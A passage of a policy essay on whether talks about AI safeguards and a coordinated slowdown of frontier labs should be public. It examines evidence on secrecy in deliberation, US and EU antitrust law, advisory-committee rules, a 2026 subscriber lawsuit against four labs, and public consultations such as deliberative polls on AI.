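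In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to answer that last question by estimating how often each member recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. They built a statistical model of how members combine private information, policy leanings and concern for reputation, and applied it to 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Like Meade and Stasavage, they found that disagreement fell after 1993. But they estimate that publicity did better overall and in recessions, while secrecy did better in booms.

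The main reason, in their account, is that members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates. So a drop in dissent can mean that people are hiding what they know or hiding their prejudices. The result suggests that a committee which argues less does not necessarily decide worse, but it depends on the model, because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right.

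Some of the debate may also have moved elsewhere. Greenspan used to visit the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning, and no transcript covers those visits. Hansen and colleagues checked this by looking only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities, and the effects became stronger.

### Central bankers and chief executives

The members of the Fed's committee are all public officials who share a legal duty and should not profit from the outcome. The executives in talks on AI safeguards would be unelected, would owe their legal duties to their companies, and would have to follow whatever the group decides.

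The finding on preparation probably carries over best, at least for government officials. They know less about frontier models than the companies do, so they have much to gain from preparing, and expecting outsiders to read the record gives them another reason to do it. The finding on timidity carries over to junior staff, who may well hesitate to ask a famous chief executive a basic question in public. It seems less likely to apply to the chief executives, who are experienced and already have strong reputations.

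Concern for reputation may also affect officials differently when they negotiate with a company. A young Fed official wants to impress markets, politicians and other economists, none of whom can see a secret meeting, so secrecy frees the official to speak. An official who hopes for a job in the AI industry can still impress a possible employer in a secret meeting. Secrecy then removes the public as an audience but leaves the company, so it may weaken the official's resolve.

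Even delayed publication, such as the Fed's five-year wait, might trouble AI companies more than it did the Fed. A central banker's old forecast harms nobody, but a plaintiff could use an executive's old admission about a dangerous model as evidence.

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes ran a laboratory experiment in which small groups decided whether to keep the status quo or change it, a choice that some decisions about AI also involve. Some groups talked and voted in secret, some voted publicly, and some had both their votes and their messages made public. In their model, either kind of publicity stops members from pooling what they know, but it also makes a group less likely to abandon the status quo when it should keep it. The groups largely behaved as the model predicted. Publicity is therefore better for people who depend on the group if a mistaken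 change would be harmful enough.

A government review of an unreleased model fits that description fairly well. The status quo is that the public cannot use the model, and wrongly clearing it could do serious harm, so publicity would make reviewers more likely to err on the safer side, by withholding it. Talks about a new voluntary safeguard are the opposite case, because the change is the precaution and publicity might make the group too slow to adopt it.

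### Do lobbyists sound more selfish in private?

The Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin studied people much more like the companies' negotiators. In research published in 2007, he interviewed lobbying consultants and compared business lobbyists' public letters to the authorities with confidential letters that became available only later. If publicity civilises people, the confidential letters should have been more selfish.

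He found the reverse. The lobbyists "sounded better, with respect to self-interest, behind closed doors than in public", in words that Mansbridge and Martin quote. The consultants explained that the head of a trade association has to satisfy members, many of whom want a fight, so a public letter is partly a performance for them. The only reader of a private letter is an official, who wants to know why the proposal would be good for everyone else.

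This is encouraging for defenders of private talks because it suggests that a company may be less belligerent in private than in public. Iaryczower and colleagues found similar behavior among the Fed's regional presidents, who responded to unemployment in their own districts only after they knew that outsiders would read their words. An audience does not always make people more public-spirited, since the people a negotiator most wants to please may be investors or members with narrow interests.

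But Naurin studied how lobbyists justified their requests, and lobbyists who have learned that officials like to hear about the public interest will mention it whatever they are asking for. Naurin's result also holds only where officials are expected to be impartial and corruption is fairly low, so that an argument from plain self-interest would fail.

The other limit is more serious for AI. Naurin's lobbyists had to argue, in Elster's terms, because the official they were trying to persuade could decide without their consent. A company negotiating a voluntary commitment can refuse to sign, so it can bargain without having to persuade anybody. Naurin's result therefore probably applies better when companies privately advise an agency on a binding rule than when they negotiate their own commitments. Researchers cannot test this on the AI talks without a record of them.

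### When privacy is acceptable

Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge reviewed much of this evidence in the report that Mansbridge edited with Martin for the American Political Science Association. They also drew on politicians' own experience. After the US Senate opened its committee meetings in the 1970s, former senator James Pearson complained that "nobody wants to admit in public that he was wrong". Warren and Mansbridge judged that the evidence for better discussion behind closed doors "seems incontrovertible". The later work on the Fed makes that look too strong, since newcomers there prepared better once they expected readers. But Warren and Mansbridge did not think that good discussion was enough to justify secrecy. They named four conditions that make a private negotiation more acceptable in a democracy:

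1. Citizens have had a chance to debate whether the talks should be private, and have agreed to it.
2. Citizens have good reason to trust the people who represent them.
3. The talks fairly represent the interests of everyone they affect.
4. The negotiators afterwards publish their reasons for the result, in enough detail for people to debate it.

The fourth condition rests on a distinction between transparency in process (access to the discussion) and transparency in rationale (access to the reasons for the outcome). Warren and Mansbridge think that the reasons are often enough. They cite an experiment in which people who learned the reasons for a decision found it about as legitimate as people who could follow the whole process did. They also admit that negotiators may publish reasons that are not the real ones, and that outsiders often cannot check without seeing the process.

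They wrote with elected legislators in mind, and the AI talks are a poor fit for their conditions. Citizens might well agree to secrecy for classified weapons tests, where the security grounds are clear, but nobody has asked them about the rest of the talks. Any trust they have in elected leaders covers only the government's negotiators. A published list of promises, as in 2023 and in the September 2026 accord, shows people the outcome but few of the reasons for it, and doesn't explain why the negotiators rejected a stronger version. The government has withheld even the outcome for the pre-release review framework.

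*Secret Government* (2021) takes a similar position on legislatures: representatives should deliberate in private, but only if outsiders can hold them to account and the participants are chosen in a particular way. Chambers put most weight on who takes part. She held that on fundamental questions, the more closed a debate is, the more important it is that every point of view is represented. Senator Schumer's forums came closer to her standard than the White House talks did, because they included critics of the industry. However, the critics' advice seems to have had little effect on the roadmap.

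## Does the law allow these talks to be private?

US law allows both kinds of private talks, but competition law limits what rival labs can agree to, whether they meet in public or in private. A separate law gives the public access to some of the outside advice that officials receive, but officials can usually arrange a meeting with executives so that this law doesn't apply.

### When rivals agree to slow down

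Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output as agreements of this kind.

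*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court might see a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, because rivals would be promising one another to hold back new models. An agreement only to slow development is milder, but it could look like a restriction too, because customers would still get better models later.

A shared safety test looks less suspicious because the labs can still compete. They might agree on how to tell whether a model helps with biological weapons, then decide separately what to build and when to sell it. The test becomes legally riskier if they also agree not to release a model until it passes.

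Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, compares several versions of this pause. The table adds the shared test, which Holland & Knight also consider easier to defend.

| What the labs do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
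| Labs develop a test together but set their own release dates | Moderate; a court would probably weigh benefits and harms |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Higher, because one lab's failed test can hold back another's products |
| Labs promise one another to pause when any of them fails | Serious risk of automatic illegality |
| Labs obey a law that orders them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

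The features that make a pact work also make it easier to challenge in court. In the two-lab example, a slowdown held only if each lab could detect cheating and expected a penalty for it. Felstead notes that a plaintiff would use written commitments, checks and penalties to prove that an agreement exists.

Good intentions may not help much in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their own profession.

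The labs' lawyers would therefore want to show that a slowdown helps competition itself. They could argue that a catastrophe would drive away customers or lead the government to shut down the industry, so preventing one preserves the market the labs compete in. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether courts should treat an agreed slowdown as "ordinary procompetitive safety cooperation".

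The argument has some force, since the accident at Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear company. But the engineers could have made the same argument about collapsing bridges and the market for bridges, so a court that accepted it would need some way to limit it, perhaps by the size of the danger. Felstead thinks a court could be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. A company's lawyer would still have to warn that it could take years in court to find out whether a judge agreed.

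### What shelter exists already?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, protects some joint work. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures case by case. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount.

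Notification can greatly reduce what companies owe. Suppose a court found that an agreement had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. The loss would be $240 million, and the companies would normally owe triple that, $720 million. With notification they would owe $240 million plus legal costs.

A joint laboratory for safety tests could probably use this protection, but a pacing agreement probably could not. The act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' separate research, and the whole purpose of a pacing agreement is to restrict that research.

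The act also protects organisations that write technical standards, provided their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have trouble meeting these conditions, so the law gives them a reason to include others. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, known as a business review letter, though companies can ask it to withhold confidential details. The letter covers only what the department currently intends to do, so a customer or a state can still sue.

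In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a general statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, this is a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may discuss the pace of development or the timing of releases. The two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. Felstead reports that they have since opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several responses asked for protection for safety work among AI labs.

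### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They asked for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

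The plaintiffs argue as follows:

1. Amodei publicly proposed that the labs slow down, and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed the same day.
2. This was an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them.
3. Slower improvement makes a subscription worth less.
4. No law or government order allowed the companies to do this.

The plaintiffs also cite the companies' discussion of competition law as evidence of intent, arguing that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that talks with Anthropic and Google had been under way for weeks.

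The case relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the alleged agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they call a collective slowdown a "shortcut". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between self-serving companies controlled its safety.

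Proving an agreement may be the hardest part. The Supreme Court decided in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals. Musk's "Dario is right" gave no date and set no limit on what his company could build. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement made the products worse, which is difficult if nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been.

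The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter in which employees of the labs asked the government to support an international effort on slowing AI. That evidence looks even weaker, because US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for something. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

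SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by separating the claims against it and sending them to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge has since refused to let the company separate itself from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling left open whether the four companies had broken the law.

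By then some of the same companies also faced the opposite demand. On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If the groups won, the companies would have to stop together, and a court order would protect them from the charge that they had conspired to do so.

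### Did the labs need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, and he gave the airline industry as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

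Lehane and Amodei may both have been right, because they were probably describing different activities. Lehane's talks seem to have been about safety work, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on computing power, training and the use of AI to improve AI. Airlines share information about near misses, often through programmes that include the federal aviation regulator, but they don't agree to fly less.

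Officials from both parties doubted that safety work needed an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said competition law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited any lab with a concern to come in and said "they would get a meeting". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for an exemption. He also compared the companies' wish for regulation to "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep out challengers.

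David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused the labs of wanting a cartel. Critics of the industry were just as hostile, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These objections are strongest against a broad exemption, which the companies may have requested. Amodei had called his waiver narrow, but Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

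Fear of competition law seems to prevent some useful work. Just Security reports that US labs are not working together to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, which means copying a model's abilities by training another one on its answers. But the fear has not stopped all cooperation. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement to share information among its members, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

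On balance, Lehane's position is convincing for shared tests and incident reports, and Amodei's for an agreed slowdown. But it is less clear that any official could grant what Amodei asked for. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, the states and the four subscribers in California still could, so only Congress could give the labs reliable protection.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create an exemption allowing AI companies to share information and help one another against certain security risks. The House has a matching bill. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) defines these risks to include theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and loss of control over critical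 infrastructure. Google supported the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

The protection has strict conditions. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would have to prove that they qualified. Price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal. The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption.

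The exemption probably would not cover a pacing agreement. A lab could argue that slowing down would reduce one of the listed risks, but the sponsors describe the bill mainly as a way to share threat information and assistance. A company that relied on the exemption for a general slowdown would be taking a large risk.

The public would learn little from the notices. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill would exempt information that companies send to the department from disclosure under public records law. The exemption is sensible for details of an attack in progress, but it could also hide that rivals had begun to coordinate.

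Senators tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that they had secured it earlier in the year, which suggests it later ran into trouble. But *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) cites a Bloomberg source who said that week that the exemption was in the bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reported that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final text in late November and hoped to pass it by the end of the year. Congress had not finished in early December, so the exemption was not yet law.

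### Meetings with officials

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it worried about private groups with hidden influence on the government. The act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders in order to get advice. Such a group has to:

- have a written charter and a membership that fairly balances different points of view;
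- announce its meetings in advance and normally let the public attend;
- keep minutes and make its papers available;
- meet only with a federal official present.

Officials can close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as classified information or trade secrets, but they have to explain why in writing. The act's rules would address several of the complaints about the 2023 White House talks, including Amba Kak's objections to who took part and to the talks being closed.

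But the act doesn't cover every conversation with an outsider. Government regulations exempt meetings where officials ask people for their individual views or only exchange information. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, a federal appeals court decided that an advisory group needs "an organized structure, a fixed membership, and a specific purpose". Four chief executives visiting the White House for one afternoon are unlikely to qualify as an advisory group.

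Companies that negotiate their own promises can also argue that they are deciding what to do themselves rather than advising the government. This argument is fairly persuasive for the commitments of 2023 and the accord of September 2026. It is weaker for the pre-release review framework, because the labs were commenting on a government document. Even then, officials could ask each lab for its own comments and never seek a joint recommendation. The act didn't cover Senator Schumer's forums, because it doesn't apply to groups that advise Congress.

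The law therefore gives officials who want privacy a reason to keep their contacts informal. If they invite the same companies every month and ask them to agree on advice, they risk having to open the meetings and add other members, which they can avoid by telephoning the companies one by one.

### Vice President Cheney's energy task force

The best-known test of these limits began in January 2001, when President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a group on energy policy. Officially, all its members were federal employees or officeholders, which would have exempted it from the act. The group published its recommendations that May. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, then sued for its records. They claimed that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so regularly that they had become members in practice.

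The 1993 decision on the health care task force gave some support to the idea of unofficial members. A trial judge let the plaintiffs seek documents that might prove there were such members, but the government refused to provide them, arguing that the demand interfered with the president's right to seek advice. In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court and told it to take that concern more seriously.

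In May 2005, the appeals court decided that outsiders count as members of such a committee only if they can vote on its decisions, or veto them where it decides by consensus. An executive could attend meetings, make a persuasive presentation and change the result without becoming a member. Since nobody claimed that the lobbyists had a vote or a veto, the plaintiffs lost and never got the records they had requested.

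The decision gives officials a clear rule, but voting is a poor measure of influence. The critics' worry about capture is that companies can shape a decision without formally making it. In 2007 The Washington Post published details from a list of the task force's visitors. The task force's staff had held at least 40 meetings with interest groups, most of them from energy industries, before they met a group of environmental organisations. By then much of the report was drafted.

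The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the September 2026 accord, could use the same rule. If only officials vote, AI companies could attend every meeting without bringing the force under the act. Even a successful lawsuit might be decided too late, since the Cheney case ended four years after the energy report appeared.

### The European car makers

The EU treaty is even more explicit about slowing technology. It bans agreements between companies that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Companies can defend an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. To use this defense, labs that agreed to hold back one kind of progress would have to show that doing so leads to a better kind.

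In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a cartel with Daimler on diesel emissions, even though the companies had not fixed prices. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the three car makers had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

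The Commission objected to only some of what the engineers had discussed. It accepted their work on a common filler neck for the tanks and on shared software for dosing the liquid. This is roughly the American distinction between developing a tool together and agreeing how far to use it. US officials brought a similar case in 1969, accusing American car makers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

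A pacing agreement would differ from the car makers' agreement in an important way, because it would hold back the source of the danger rather than the protection against it. The closest parallel in AI would be a promise among labs not to test their models more thoroughly than a common standard requires. A standards body could gradually bring this about, even without any talk of slowing down, if its minimum became the most testing that any lab did.

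### Presence, publication or silence?

Having a government official in the room gives rival labs less legal protection than they might hope. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that officials who had "winked at" the scheme could not make it legal. In September 2026, the White House advised the labs to agree on standards among themselves. That advice would be a weak defence if the standards broke the law.

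Congress can give government presence more legal weight. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that help with national defence at the president's request can get a legal defence against competition claims. In return, the government announces in advance the meetings where the companies work out their agreement, antitrust officials attend, and a full transcript is made. The public can attend unless there is a legal reason to close the meeting. The government used this law to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The law is usually used to increase supply, so it would be an awkward basis for a slowdown, but it shows that Congress has been willing to give companies legal protection in exchange for a record of their talks.

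For shared safety research, existing law mostly favours publication. Labs that notify the government of a joint venture face lower damages, and the government publishes a notice naming the members and the venture's purpose. A business review letter also becomes public. Neither process requires the labs to let outsiders listen to their discussions, so the labs can explore ideas in private and then disclose their plans.

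Legal risk pushes companies to keep quiet about an agreed slowdown. The subscribers built their case from executives' public statements, so a cautious lawyer will now advise a chief executive not to praise a rival's plan on X. But secrecy protects companies poorly in the long term, because plaintiffs who get past the early stages of a case can demand emails and question executives under oath. A secret pact would also look worse to a jury than a public one.

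The labs' safest way to slow down together is to ask Congress to require it. They can lobby jointly for a law, as long as they don't privately carry out the slowdown while they wait, and each can obey the law afterwards without conspiring with anyone. Amodei's legislative proposals of 30 November take this approach, and Congress normally holds its hearings and votes in public.

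## What has public deliberation on AI produced?

Few people get to speak at congressional hearings, though anyone can watch them. Since 2023, governments, universities and AI companies have tried other ways of finding out what the public wants from AI, including weekend discussions among several hundred people at a time. These efforts have collected a lot of thoughtful opinion, but it is much harder to find rules or products that changed as a result.

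### Four ways to consult the public

Polls, written consultations, hearings and mini-publics differ in who takes part, what participants learn before they answer, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

| Form | Who takes part? | What do they learn first? | Who has to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of the population | Usually nothing | Nobody |
| Written consultation | Anyone who chooses to write | Only what they find out for themselves | The agency, if it is proposing a binding rule; otherwise nobody |
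| Legislative hearing | Witnesses whom a committee invites | Most are already experts or have a stake in the issue | Witnesses answer questions, but legislators need not act |
| Mini-public | A group that resembles the population | A balanced briefing and answers from experts | Nobody, unless the organiser has promised a reply |

Only a mini-public gives ordinary people both time to study an issue and a chance to discuss it with others who disagree, but a written consultation can have more legal force. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it has to answer the important comments, and a court may overturn the rule if it doesn't. The government has no such duty when it makes a general request for ideas, as the White House did in its 2025 consultation on AI.

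### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an action plan for American leadership in AI within 180 days. The White House science office invited ideas from 6 February to 15 March. The White House (2025) said it had wanted to hear from academics, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments, but did not mention individual citizens. Individuals nevertheless sent most of the 10,068 responses that officials published in April. That total excludes duplicates, according to NITRD, the federal research programme that posted the responses.

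The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to sort the responses. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of them, about 93%, to individuals. More than 90% of these were very short and negative and made no substantive proposal, and about 40% were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. Around 95% discussed AI and copyright, often including the effects on artists.

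The think tank also identified 721 submissions from organisations. Advocacy groups tended to write about ethics, civil rights, data and copyright. Frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, found a similar divide after reading 45 submissions closely and having a language model classify the rest. Most companies wanted light regulation, though Anthropic argued for safety, while civil society groups wanted accountability and protection from harm. They called the responses a "representative snapshot of America's opinions", but the responses weren't representative because people chose whether to write. They also removed 485 comments that offered no usable policy advice. One example was a comment that AI "has no place in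 the future of America", which is an opinion about AI policy even though it isn't constructive.

The White House published its plan on 23 July. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the comments from organisations. The plan adopted popular requests for AI education, more electricity for data centres and cooperation between government and industry. It left out three of the organisations' most common priorities: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It also gave high priority to the issue of "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

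Officials were right not to treat the comments as votes, since artists had a strong reason to write and most people did not. But almost every individual who responded wrote about copyright, and the plan does not mention it. Trump did warn in his speech that day against enforcing copyright so strictly that it held back innovation.

The administration consulted less widely the next year. Its June 2026 order on reviewing frontier models provided for no comment period or hearing, as Dhar (2026) pointed out in *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs*.

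### How a deliberative poll works

The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which the political scientist James Fishkin directs, runs a kind of mini-public called a deliberative poll. In October 2023 it held one with Meta on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure, which went as follows in the United States:

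1. The polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 people from its online panel. This first survey recorded their opinions, and 1,357 of them were interested in taking part.
2. The organisers invited 968 of the interested people to the event and kept the other 389 as a control group, who would only answer surveys.
3. Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked it.
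4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had been silent and stepped in when someone was rude.
5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.
6. Participants and the control group answered the survey again.

393 Americans took part, and 238 people in the control group completed the second survey. Parallel events in Brazil, Germany and Spain brought the totals to 1,545 participants and 1,108 control group members. All participants discussed the same 38 proposals over a single weekend.

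The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the event. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group. The researchers then attribute 9 points of the participants' 12-point rise to the event, because news reports or the survey itself could explain the other 3.

Ideally the organisers would choose people at random, but this forum only came close. People had joined YouGov's panel by choice, and fewer than one in ten of the Americans interviewed took part. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, education and race, but this can't fully correct for any greater interest in technology among participants. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, probably a much higher share than among Americans in general at the time. Chang and colleagues were therefore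 a little too confident when they wrote that the results apply to each country's whole population.

### What people told Meta

Meta held another forum in October 2024 on how AI agents should personalise their help (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). In November 2025 it asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The table shows some of the largest changes of opinion from the 2023 forum and from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's (2026) report on AI glasses.

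| Forum | Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023, US | Use people's past conversations without informing them | 36% opposed | 52% opposed |
| Chatbots, 2023, Spain | Remind users in every answer that they are talking to a bot | 22% in favour | 6% in favour |
| AI glasses, 2025, US | Let the glasses watch constantly and decide what to record | 55% opposed | 73% opposed |
| AI glasses, 2025, US | Let workplaces and schools set their own rules | 63% in favour | 80% in favour |
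| AI glasses, 2025, US | Have no rules for using the glasses in public | 48% opposed | 65% opposed |

Not all of these shifts mean that people changed their minds. Opposition to glasses that are always watching rose by 18 points, but support fell by only 2. The share of people who were undecided or in the middle fell by the other 16. Support for using past conversations without telling anyone fell by almost 10 points, from 44% to 34%, and the group went from leaning in favour to a majority against.

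Participants' views on who should decide also varied by setting. By the end of the forum on glasses, 84% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in private, while 80% wanted workplaces and schools to decide for their own premises. Only 39% wanted the government to decide for public places.

### Six companies and 503 people

In November 2025, the Stanford lab held a separate forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which held private talks about safety standards the following year, were not among the six companies.

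Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. They were more open to those uses if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess from location or language. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

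The companies welcomed these findings but committed to little. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said they showed the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's "key focus areas". Meta hoped the forum would become a blueprint for more collaboration, but its account doesn't name any product it would change. When the public agrees with a company's existing priorities, outsiders can't tell whether the public had any influence.

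### Panels without a company behind them

The European Commission recently finished a citizens' panel on "democratic resilience", with AI as one of several topics. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and made 23 recommendations in November 2026. Their requests included more transparent political decisions, reliable information and safer online spaces. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, but that statement doesn't oblige it to adopt any of them, and it has had only a few weeks to act.

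A smaller assembly in Switzerland dealt only with AI. EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, organised it in November 2025 with the University of Geneva and Demoscan. Forty participants identified five major issues and wrote 20 proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* also draws on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. No government convened the assembly, so politicians can presumably ignore its proposals without explaining why.

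Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, the lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's AI law. The law covers systems that make predictions or decisions about people, for instance in housing and health care. A survey's margin of error in percentage points is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of people surveyed. This gives about 7 points for the national group and 14 for the Colorado group, so the Colorado percentages are very approximate.

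The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, repeatedly consults people in many countries online through its Global Dialogues. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the project asked who should decide how much autonomy AI agents have, and connected its work to Stanford's forum for the six companies.

As far as the public record shows, no mini-public has yet been asked to decide how fast frontier labs should go. The Swiss participants came closest, in spontaneous remarks at the end of their assembly. The EPFL AI Center quotes their view that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

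In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published eleven days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposed an assembly to deliberate on how fast frontier AI should advance. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier labs and national governments. Independence would help its legitimacy, but without a government behind it, the assembly could not make a lab slow down.

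### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

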